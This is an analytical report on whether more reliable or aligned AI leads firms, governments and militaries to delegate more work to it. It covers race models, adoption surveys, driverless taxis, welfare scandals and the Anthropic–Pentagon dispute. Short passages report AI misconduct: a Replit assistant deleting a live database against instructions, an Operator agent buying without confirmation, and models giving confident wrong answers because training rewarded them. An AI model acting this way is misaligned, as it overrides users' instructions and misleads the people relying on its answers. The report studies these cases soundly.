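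A firm has only so many invoices to pay. Once an AI agent handles all of them, making it more reliable will reduce the total number of mistakes, unless the firm also stops checking the agent's work. Limits on automation are harder to identify for an AI developer, which can always try to build a more capable model, or for a government, which can extend automation from tax collection to policing. Risk compensation could therefore be large across the economy even if it is modest in a single office.

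Trammell doesn't claim that the effect is large for AI. The model has one laboratory and no competitors, and the laboratory sets its plans after seeing the safety work, which gives it the most room to compensate by taking more risk. If its plans were already fixed, extra safety work would make them safer. Trammell does suggest that RLHF may have made some laboratories comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have, but this is a guess about their motives, much like Critch's.

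People respond to how safe they believe they are, and they may be wrong. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* suggested telling people when a project reduces risk by less than they think, because otherwise the project could do more harm than good. A vendor that advertised a payment agent as nearly error-free after a small improvement could lead customers to delegate more to it, even though its failure rate had not fallen enough to offset the added risk.

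None of this evidence shows how firms respond to more reliable AI agents, nor would a falling failure rate. To measure the response, a researcher would need to know, before and after an upgrade, how many payments a firm's agent handled, how large they were, how many a person checked, and how much money was misdirected in total. Comparing the firm with similar firms that didn't upgrade would help separate the effect of reliability from the general growth in AI use.

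### Safety work that replaces other safety work

A developer can also respond to other people's safety work by doing less of its own, which economists call crowding out. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models how a developer builds a general-purpose system and a specialist then adapts it, as a vendor might adapt a language model for payments. In this model, a weak safety rule applied only to the specialist can make the final product less safe.

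Their simplest version shows how, with numbers chosen here for illustration. The product earns 2 for each unit of safety, which the two companies split equally. Each company pays the square of the safety it adds. With no rule, each adds half a unit, so the product has a safety level of 1 and the developer makes 0.75. Now a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 0.9. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist will still raise the product to 0.9, because complying is slightly profitable. The developer then makes 0.9 instead of 0.75, so it stops investing in safety, and the product's safety level falls from 1 to 0.9.

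Laufer and colleagues find that suitable rules for both companies can prevent this and even leave both better off. They reduce every kind of harm to a single safety score and do not model rival developers, but their result still matters for estimating the benefits of alignment research. If a vendor adopts a new method for catching an agent's errors, the developer of the underlying model may spend less on preventing them, and the firm that buys the agent may see little change in reliability.

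### When developers compete

Competition gives companies another reason to use a safety gain to improve performance instead of reducing risk. Robert Trager and four colleagues modelled this in 2022 as a trade-off between safety and performance, and Modeling Cooperation turned their model into an interactive tool. In the model, a company can reach a maximum performance at each level of safety. A breakthrough in alignment lets the company either make its system safer at the same performance or get ahead of its rivals with a better-performing system that is as dangerous as the old one. If every company chooses performance, the systems they deploy can be as dangerous as before the breakthrough.

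The benefit remains if companies are already close to the highest performance they can reach, because they then have no practical way to turn the extra safety into performance. Modeling Cooperation concludes that small safety improvements may help most when companies are not safety-conscious, because careless companies already push performance as far as they can. This resembles the first row of the table for Christiano's rule, where firms that put little weight on reliability gain most in quality. In some versions of the model, a breakthrough raises the total risk, but this requires assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers unlikely to hold in practice. The model also leaves out the possibility that safer methods encourage researchers to raise the performance limit.

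*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a preliminary draft, applies similar reasoning to two states racing to use a dangerous technology. Each state can wait until it understands the technology better, use a safer version, or use a more powerful version that is more likely to cause a disaster for both. Making the powerful version safer can raise the overall risk at first, because it tempts states that would otherwise have chosen the less powerful one. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvement lowers the risk. That level is lower for states that are more hostile to each other, because they were willing to use the powerful version anyway. The draft is about winning a decisive advantage, so it has little bearing on decisions such as whether to automate a tax office.

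Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, build a model in which better performance usually makes safety more expensive. They note that the two may conflict little or not at all where buyers accept only safe products, and give self-driving cars as an example. A company in such a market has less reason to sacrifice reliability and more reason to use it to win customers. Accidents may then fall quickly while people hand over the driving to AI.

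### Races against a safety threshold

Newer models of the AI race let companies change speed along the way. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at its own steady rate. If the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race at full speed or develop only as fast as safety improves.

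Whether the firms race or pace themselves depends on the hazard rate above the threshold, which is the chance of disaster per unit of time. Let *s* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. In an equilibrium, neither firm can gain by changing its strategy alone. If the hazard rate is below (1 − *s*)(α − β), two firms that start level at the threshold cannot sustain permanent pacing in the model's main type of equilibrium. If it is above (1 − *s*)α, racing whatever happens is no longer an equilibrium. Between these values, the firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.

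With α = 2, β = 1 and a constant hazard of 0.25 above the threshold, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1 if safety advances at half of top speed, so the firms cannot sustain pacing. If alignment research speeds up and safety advances at 0.9 of top speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. The same hazard is then high enough to support pacing and rule out all-out racing. Progress on alignment slows developers down in this example because they have less to gain by running ahead of safety when it advances almost as fast as they can.

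But if alignment research also lowers the hazard of being above the threshold to 0.05, the hazard falls below both cutoffs and the firms can no longer sustain pacing. Faster progress on safety encourages restraint by letting developers keep up with each new model, but a method that makes a poorly understood model slightly less likely to cause a disaster can encourage a race. People might describe either as progress on alignment.

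When firms pace themselves, they develop AI exactly as fast as safety improves, so faster alignment research brings more capable AI sooner without adding any risk of disaster. In the model, this is a pure gain because the only harm is a disaster that ends the firms' profits. Someone who agrees with Kulveit and colleagues would also count the harm of people becoming unnecessary.

Fudenberg and Koh also show that secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that can hide its newest AI models until it deploys them can build up a lead before its rival responds. Their analysis leaves out some things that matter for judging alignment research. Safety progress arrives at a fixed rate, so nobody decides how much research to do. There are only two firms, and customers don't decide how much work to delegate.

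Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), assumes that a firm that stops developing a technology can't start again, and that the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it. Each firm compares the proportional rise in profit from a little more development with the risk of disaster. Research that lowered the risk at every stage would give firms reason to develop further before stopping, so they might end up with more advanced technology. The model then lets them use it indefinitely at no further risk, so it excludes structural risk by assumption.

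The standard of reliability a firm waits for may also depend on how many rivals it has. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that beyond a certain number of firms, all of them race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago News (*Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it might as well try to win. A firm that would wait if it were alone may therefore accept a lower standard when it has many rivals.

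Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models such a race with illustrative numbers. Three laboratories take AI from automating machine-learning engineering to outperforming top human scientists. If they race, this takes 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule chosen to serve their joint interests, it would take 69 months and the chance would be 4.1%. If they kept racing but each had to devote 25% of its computing to safety, up from 5%, the chance would be 53.6%. In this scenario, more safety work lowers the risk considerably even in a race, but slowing down lowers it far more.

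The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not an estimate of the real danger. When Gan lowers it to 25%, competition for the prize explains less of the risk, but still much of it. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when AI surpasses human scientists, and leaves customer income out of what the laboratories try to maximise. The model can therefore suggest how soon very capable AI might arrive, but not how much work a finance director or a tax office would then give it.

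## Whether unreliability holds businesses back

Statistics offices and central banks now ask businesses how much they use AI and what stops them from using it more. If unreliability is a major obstacle, firms without AI should often mention errors or distrust, and firms should delegate more work to AI as it makes fewer mistakes. The surveys test the first prediction fairly directly, but the second needs other evidence, because a firm can use AI every day without delegating much to it.

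### How many firms use AI, and for how much

Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary widely. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share of American businesses using AI at between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. But when central banks and Macquarie University surveyed senior executives in four countries at about the same time, 78% of the American firms reported some use, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) says such gaps arise partly because surveys that ask about particular uses give lower figures than surveys that ask executives whether their firm uses any AI technology at all. The ONS itself found that 35% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in June 2026.

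Delegation is much rarer than use on any of these measures. The Census Bureau asked firms that use AI whether it had replaced a task previously done by an employee in the past six months, and 10.1% said yes, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, which gives national figures for comparison. That is about 2% of all American firms. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, report that 71% of the firms that had replaced tasks did so for only a small number of them. (Only about 10% of the businesses contacted answered the survey, though that still came to some 117,000.)

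European firms report something similar. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, a European Central Bank paper by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, found that around 70% of firms used AI to some extent in late 2025 but only 7% made significant use of it. In the UK, 10% of the firms that use AI told the ONS that they use it extensively.

Delegation appears to be growing from a low base. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) reports that 13.7% of businesses using AI had AI-based decision-making systems, up from 5.7% a year earlier. AI use rose from 12.2% to 19.2% of businesses over that year, so the share of all Canadian businesses with such systems rose from about 0.7% to 2.6%. The survey doesn't record which decisions these systems make, or whether a person has to approve them.

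### The reasons firms give

Three surveys covered doubts about the quality of AI as well as cost, skills and usefulness. The European Central Bank ran one. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York ran another, of firms in New York and northern New Jersey, and Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports its results. The third is the Census Bureau's survey, which is the source of the North Carolina figures.

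| Survey | Firms asked | Doubts about AI's quality | No use for AI | Lack of skills or knowledge | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues | All except significant users | 13% | 16% | 25% | 9% |
| Liberty Street Economics | Non-users | More than a third | About half | About a third | Among the least cited |
| NC Department of Commerce | Firms with no plans to use AI | 13% | 63% | 22% | 7% |

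The North Carolina answer under "doubts" was that the technology is not mature enough, which is vaguer than distrust of its output. The euro area percentages for all the reasons add up to about 100%, which suggests that each firm's answer counted once. The New York firms, however, could evidently give several reasons, so the 13% and the "more than a third" are more compatible than they look. Many firms have doubts about accuracy, but few consider them the main obstacle.

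These figures are evidence against a simple version of the view that unreliability holds businesses back. Making AI more truthful will not persuade a roofing company to buy it if the company sees no use for it. But some firms that report no use for AI may be partly concerned about errors. A firm whose work leaves no room for mistakes might well say that the work doesn't suit AI, and about a quarter of the New York non-users said that AI is not yet good enough to benefit them.

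Distrust is also more common in some of the industries most familiar with AI. In the euro area, 23% of firms in information technology and research cited distrust of AI's results, compared with 9% in accommodation and transport. Only 11% of the technology and research firms said AI was not useful to them, the lowest share among the service industries. Perhaps firms worry more about errors once they have found a use for AI. But only 1% of firms backed by venture capital cited distrust, and those firms are among the most advanced users.

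Distrust also doesn't necessarily keep firms from using AI. Technology and research firms have the highest share of significant users of any sector. Firms less than five years old cite distrust more often than older firms, but Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues (2026) found in *Adopting and investing in AI* that they were about twice as likely as firms in general to make significant use of AI. A firm can use a system it distrusts if someone checks the output.

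### Reliability and use since 2024

If firms were waiting for AI to become reliable, their use of it should have grown slowly while its reliability improved slowly. Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability in four parts, including the consistency score described earlier. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general research tasks and 26 airline customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund. They ran every task five times, tried five rewordings of the instructions, and made the model's tools fail at random 20% of the time.

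Over those two years, reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on the research tasks. Recent models estimate their chances of success more accurately and break fewer rules, such as the rule against changing a booking without authorisation. The rule models broke most often was to charge or refund the right amount, an error that would worry businesses more than most. Recent models still often succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next, and small models are often at least as consistent as large ones. Many models cope well when a tool breaks but do worse when someone rephrases the request.

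Business use of AI grew quickly over roughly the same period. The share of Canadian businesses using it tripled between 2024 and 2026, and the share among service firms in the New York region rose from 25% to 61%. Most firms evidently adopted AI without waiting for agents that behave the same way every time.

The way businesses mostly use AI helps explain this. Among American firms whose workers use generative AI, Bonney and colleagues found that 85% use it for writing or editing and about half use it to search for information. A person usually reads the result before it has any effect. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. They point out that AI coding assistants were widely adopted despite their faults because programmers review the code.

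So reliability may have little effect on whether a firm uses AI but a large effect on how much authority it gives the AI. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before moving an agent from a trial into regular use, as aviation regulators do for aircraft. They also warn that firms could use good scores to justify deploying an agent too early, since an agent can be consistent and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user doesn't share. This is a version of Dai's worry, but about a test instead of a solution.

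### How firms deploy agents they don't fully trust

Between April and November 2025, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams at firms that use agents and surveyed practitioners about 86 systems in regular or trial use (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). When asked for their top priority in development, 38% of practitioners chose technical performance, which includes reliability, while 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance.

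According to Pan and colleagues, firms manage to use agents despite their reliability problems by restricting what the agents can do. About 68% of the agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. Some agents can read a company's systems but not change them. One of these investigates faults in live software and writes a report, and an engineer decides what to do. Other agents work in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the system, until their output passes a set of checks. Just over half of the agents serve the firm's own employees, who can spot a mistake before it reaches a customer.

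Firms limit the number of steps an agent takes because the chance of a mistake grows with each one. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent. It will complete ten steps without a mistake about 90% of the time, but a hundred steps only 37% of the time. If better training cuts the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1%, the agent can complete a hundred steps about 90% of the time. A firm that requires a 90% success rate could then let the agent take ten times as many steps between checks. The firm wouldn't need to buy a new system, so a survey that asks whether firms use AI would record no change.

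This is good evidence that low reliability limits delegation in the firms that have agents. It is less clear that alignment research would relax the limit. Pan and colleagues found that teams get reliability mainly from the design of the surrounding system, such as fixed sequences of tasks and restricted tools, and that 70% of the interviewed teams used models without further training. One team kept running old models because new ones broke its agent. But the models' developers had already trained them to follow instructions, so the teams may depend on alignment work that they never see.

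Pan and colleagues studied systems that had reached users, so their results can't show how many agents firms abandoned as too unreliable. The researchers also suggest that firms may deliberately keep people involved even after the agents improve.

### Driverless taxis

A driverless taxi is a harder test than an agent that writes reports, because it has nobody on board to catch a mistake. In August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Cruise, controlled by General Motors, to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

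On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. An engineering review that Cruise commissioned found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and so had started a manoeuvre meant for minor accidents.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Officials complained that the company had not disclosed the dragging when it first met them. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide. In December 2024, General Motors ended its funding for the taxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

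Waymo kept its permits. It provided about 100,000 paid rides a week in August 2024 and 250,000 by spring 2025. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and other Waymo researchers analyzed 56.7 million miles that the company's cars had driven without a human at the wheel. They estimated that the cars had about 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The 85% estimate has a wide margin of error because such crashes are rare, and Waymo has an interest in the result.

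The contrast supports the link from reliability to delegation better than any of the surveys do. The company with the strong safety record took over more of the driving, while the company whose car failed badly had to stop. But Cruise stopped because a regulator could withdraw its permit, and its lack of candour counted against it as well as the crash. Few firms need a permit to use a payment agent, so a regulator couldn't stop most of them this way.

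A visible fault doesn't always halt a service, even where a regulator is watching. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, but it kept carrying passengers while it dealt with the fault. Its overall safety record presumably made continuing the service easier to defend. The halt assumption, that leaders hold back a system while they can see an unsolved safety problem in it, fits Cruise in 2023 much better than Waymo in 2025.

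Neither company's experience reveals much about research on intent alignment. The Cruise car misjudged what had happened to it, which is a failure of perception, not of motive. Waymo's lower crash rates come from sensors, maps, driving software and years of testing, and this engineering alone was enough to let a machine take over a driver's job.

### Companies that brought people back

Customer service has less formal oversight than taxis, and some firms have replaced customer-service staff before AI could do the whole job. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs, saying an AI voice assistant had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. After the union took the dispute to the national workplace tribunal,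 the bank reversed the cuts in August. It admitted that it had not properly considered the needs of the business and that the jobs were not redundant.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, delegated more work to AI and reversed less of it. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that focusing too much on cost had lowered service quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, but it kept the assistant.

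Each case supports both sides of the dispute. The two companies deployed AI that wasn't ready, as Christiano and others would expect, and customers put up with worse service. But poor performance brought some of the work back to people. If the bank's assistant had worked as well as its managers believed, the 45 jobs would have been lost permanently. The assistant's unreliability protected those workers only because a union could show that the bank was wrong about its call volumes.

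Both companies are well publicised, and firms whose AI works or fails quietly attract less attention. According to Liberty Street Economics, 4% of the New York region's service firms that use AI laid off workers because of it in the six months to August 2026, while about 15% hired fewer people than they otherwise would have. This slower kind of delegation may be harder to undo, because a firm that leaves posts unfilled has no dismissals to reverse.

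### Misaligned or merely mistaken

Businesses also rely on models with well-known faults. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ran OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort on AA-Omniscience, its test of factual knowledge. It reported in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) that, of the questions the model did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59% instead of declining to answer. If a model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% would mean that it answered about 24 of the other 40 wrongly and declined to answer 16. A business may accept that from a model that drafts and codes well, particularly if its staff can look up the facts.

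Guessing is an alignment failure when a model has good internal evidence that it doesn't know the answer but gives one anyway because its training rewarded confident answers. In that case, it is not really trying to give its user what they want. A model that guesses because it can't tell what it knows lacks a skill. Rabanser and colleagues tested something close to this skill by checking whether models were more confident when they succeeded than when they failed. Recent models have generally improved at this on the airline tasks, but some of the newest did worse than their predecessors on the research tasks.

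The incidents that Rabanser and colleagues collected are equally hard to classify as alignment failures or incompetence. A coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without getting the user's confirmation. These resemble alignment failures because the systems acted against what their users had asked for, but a model that had lost track of the instruction would have done the same. Refunding the wrong amount is more likely to be incompetence.

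Firms that report distrusting AI's output in surveys don't separate these causes either. Alignment research could therefore remove only part of the restraint that unreliability puts on delegation. The size of that part is unknown and probably differs by task. An AI that handles refunds would mainly need to calculate better, while one with permission to delete data would also need to follow its user's instructions.

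### Which tasks wait

High stakes alone do not keep businesses from using AI. Finance and banking is one of the most common fields for the agents that Pan and colleagues studied, alongside technology and corporate services. One firm in the New York survey uses AI for accounts payable and receivable, with human oversight. Firms in such fields seem to respond to high stakes mostly by having a person make the final decision.

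A firm also has more reason to keep a person checking an AI agent's work when mistakes are slow to come to light, because it can't easily establish that the agent is reliable, even if it is. Developers can run automated tests on a coding agent's work and learn within minutes whether the code runs. Pan and colleagues contrast this with AI agents used in insurance, whose mistakes may emerge only through financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment.

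Some firms are waiting for legal clarity more than for better models. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, reports a 2025 Eurostat survey of EU firms that had considered AI but not used it. About 70% cited a lack of expertise, 54% unclear legal consequences and 53% data protection, while 18% said AI would not be useful. The AI Council notes that only 11.1% of firms were in this group, but they matter here because they had come closer to adopting AI than firms that never considered it.

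Canadian businesses in information and cultural industries (21.9%) and in health care and social assistance (17.6%) were the most likely to name regulatory concerns as a barrier. A more reliable agent would make fewer mistakes for a hospital or its insurer to pay for, but it would still be unclear which of them has to pay. Governments could speed up delegation in these fields by clarifying the law, even without progress on alignment, or slow it down by making firms liable for what their agents do.

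## Whether unreliability holds governments and armed forces back

Governments may have less reason than businesses to wait for reliable systems. A business that relies on faulty software may lose customers, but a welfare office won't lose applicants, because the people it wrongs have nowhere else to apply. Those people, rather than the office, also suffer much of the harm from its mistakes. Governments also run the tax offices, police forces and armies whose need for human staff, according to Kulveit and colleagues, gives ordinary people some influence over the state.

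### Two benefits scandals

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, automated the search for people who had received too much in welfare payments. Software took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits. An expert witness at the later public inquiry explained in The Conversation that averaging assumes steady earnings all year, which many students and part-time workers don't have. Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. Averaging shows A$500 a fortnight all year, so the student seems to have hidden income and gets a bill for benefits that the welfare office had paid correctly.

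The government raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, according to *Accountability and justice*, a paper that called for the inquiry. It pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. A later government put the number of victims at more than 500,000 in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

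The fault was publicly known well before the government stopped averaging incomes in November 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that the public was criticising the scheme heavily by the end of 2016. Tribunals had also repeatedly ruled against the method in individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Legal action finally stopped the averaging. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, and the next year the government settled a class action and cancelled the debts it had based on averaging.

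The Robodebt software did what its operators wanted, so better intent alignment would not have helped the student. It would also have scored almost perfectly on Rabanser and colleagues' measure of consistency, because it made the same mistake whenever it processed the same records. The case is evidence of how long a government will tolerate a visible error when other people bear the harm.

In 2013, the Dutch tax authority introduced a risk model to choose which childcare benefit claims its staff should check for fraud. The authority treated dual nationality as a sign of risk, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). Staff reviewed the claims that the model picked out, but Amnesty International found that they had no information about why a claim had scored highly. They treated small mistakes, such as a late document (DutchNews, 2023), as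 fraud and ordered families to repay thousands of euros. The authority was still using the model when the scandal became public in 2018.

The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents, though the exact number is disputed. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that the finance ministry paid €30,000 or more to at least 20,000 parents who were not victims. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authority had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, AP reported, and the government resigned the next month.

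Claimants, lawyers and a court stopped one government, and journalists and members of parliament exposed the other. Neither government stopped because its own officials decided that the error rate was too high. These cases may not be typical, since an agency that quietly rejected faulty software would not have caused a scandal. But they show that a government can keep using a system for years after its faults are obvious.

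### Language models in government

In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 of its staff how Google's Gemini model could draft federal regulations. At a later meeting, according to notes that ProPublica reviewed, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said the department wanted rules that were "good enough", not perfect or even very good. He expected Gemini to produce a draft in 20 minutes and wanted each rule to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days.

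The presenter at the demonstration thought Gemini could do 80–90% of the writing, with staff correcting it. The sample it produced looked like a proposed rule but seemed to lack the text that would become law. The department, whose rules help keep aeroplanes in the air and stop gas pipelines from exploding, had already used AI to draft an aviation rule. Mike Horton, its former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules.

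Staff are supposed to catch the errors, but the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. Cuts like these can increase delegation to AI even if nobody trusts it more, because fewer people are left to do the work. The courts may be a stronger check. US agencies must show that they reached a rule through reasoned decision-making, and former officials warn in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) that judges may overturn rules written with AI.

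The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) used a much cruder tool in 2025. President Trump had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and Sahil Lavingia, an engineer at the Department of Government Efficiency, thought that was too little time to do it by hand. By his second day he had written a program that used a language model to identify contracts the VA could cancel. The program processed only about the first 2,500 words of each contract. ProPublica found that it valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It also marked the department's internet service for cancellation.

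The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing machine for cancer research. Lavingia admitted that the program made mistakes and said he would never recommend that anyone simply follow its output. He and the VA said people had reviewed every contract before cancelling it. Nobody outside the department knows how carefully they did so, or how many of the contracts they would have cancelled without the program's list.

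Officials in these two departments had deadlines to meet and hoped that their staff would correct the AI's errors. They did not argue that AI had become reliable. Their use of it supports Christiano's view that organisations will use AI even when it is unreliable. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if the AI improved, since a department that accepts rough drafts today might accept better ones without review.

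The United Arab Emirates plans to go further. In April 2025 it announced that it would use AI to help write laws and recommend changes to existing ones. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the country's vice-president and the ruler of Dubai, said this would make lawmaking faster and more precise, and the government expected AI to speed it up by 70%. Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, aims to automate all of its government processes by 2027. The promise of precision is partly a claim about reliability, but speed is again the main attraction. The country also resembles the rentier states that Kulveit and colleagues describe, since it has long relied largely on oil revenue and charges no personal income tax.

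### The Pentagon's contract with xAI

On 14 July 2025, the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, according to AFP's *Pentagon inks contracts for Musk's xAI, competitors* (2025). A week earlier, xAI had updated its chatbot, Grok, which then posted antisemitic messages. xAI had apologised days before the announcement.

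The timing doesn't prove that officials considered the fault and decided to accept it. They had probably negotiated most of the contract before the update, and the $200 million was a spending limit rather than a committed sum. But they had later chances to reconsider. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to the Pentagon about the contract in September, and Annett and Giordano describe a later plan to bring Grok into both classified and unclassified military networks. Grok's fault was as easy to see as a safety problem can be, so the case counts against the halt assumption, at least for the Pentagon.

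Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has said that he considers delay a danger. In a speech reported by Air University, he listed testing and evaluation among the barriers that the department now treats as "operational risks". GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes a new board that can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. An army that cuts testing short may delegate to AI sooner even if the systems have not improved.

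### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did not object to most military work. Its contract terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not enforce these limits technically or see how the Pentagon was using its models.

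In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all of its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, gave a different reason for keeping each one in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026).

Amodei objected to autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. He wrote that the most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that such weapons would need oversight and safeguards that did not yet exist. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says 'we are patriotic Americans'* (Ma, 2026) reports that he said in an interview soon afterwards that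 the company was "not categorically against" fully autonomous weapons.

He objected to mass domestic surveillance because he considered it incompatible with democratic values. The US government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble these scattered details into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei told CBS News that this had never been useful to the government before AI. (Anthropic also told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, which is a point about reliability, but the objection didn't depend on it.)

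Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's abilities and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He did not say Claude was unsafe. He gave the company three days to agree and said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage military systems. He also threatened to declare Claude essential to national security and force Anthropic to supply it without restrictions.

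Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the designation. Within hours, the United States and Israel began large air strikes on Iran. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported the military's assurance that humans made the final decisions. The dispute shows that the Pentagon would not let a supplier rule out handing lethal decisions to AI, but given that assurance, it is not evidence that the Pentagon had done so.

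The case for the designation rested partly on a fear of disobedience. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. The district court found that Anthropic had no technical means to do this once the Pentagon had deployed a model. It ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. It also noted that officials had kept discussing how to use Anthropic's newer Mythos model, which the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun to deploy.

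A different court, the federal appeals court in Washington, has upheld a second designation, which the Pentagon made under another law. It ruled 2–1 on 25 September that the department had sufficient grounds to treat Claude as a national-security risk, Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it.

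### Which objections better AI would remove

The two sides disagreed about what Claude could do and who should decide how to use it. More reliable AI would settle only part of that disagreement.

| Objection | Would more reliable AI remove it? | What else could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes too many mistakes to choose targets (Amodei) | Yes, given evidence that it works | Human approval of each attack |
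| Autonomous weapons lack oversight and safeguards (Amodei) | Only in part | New rules and institutions |
| Mass surveillance is incompatible with democracy (Amodei) | No | A law restricting surveillance |
| A company should not limit lawful military operations (Hegseth) | No | Limits set by Congress |

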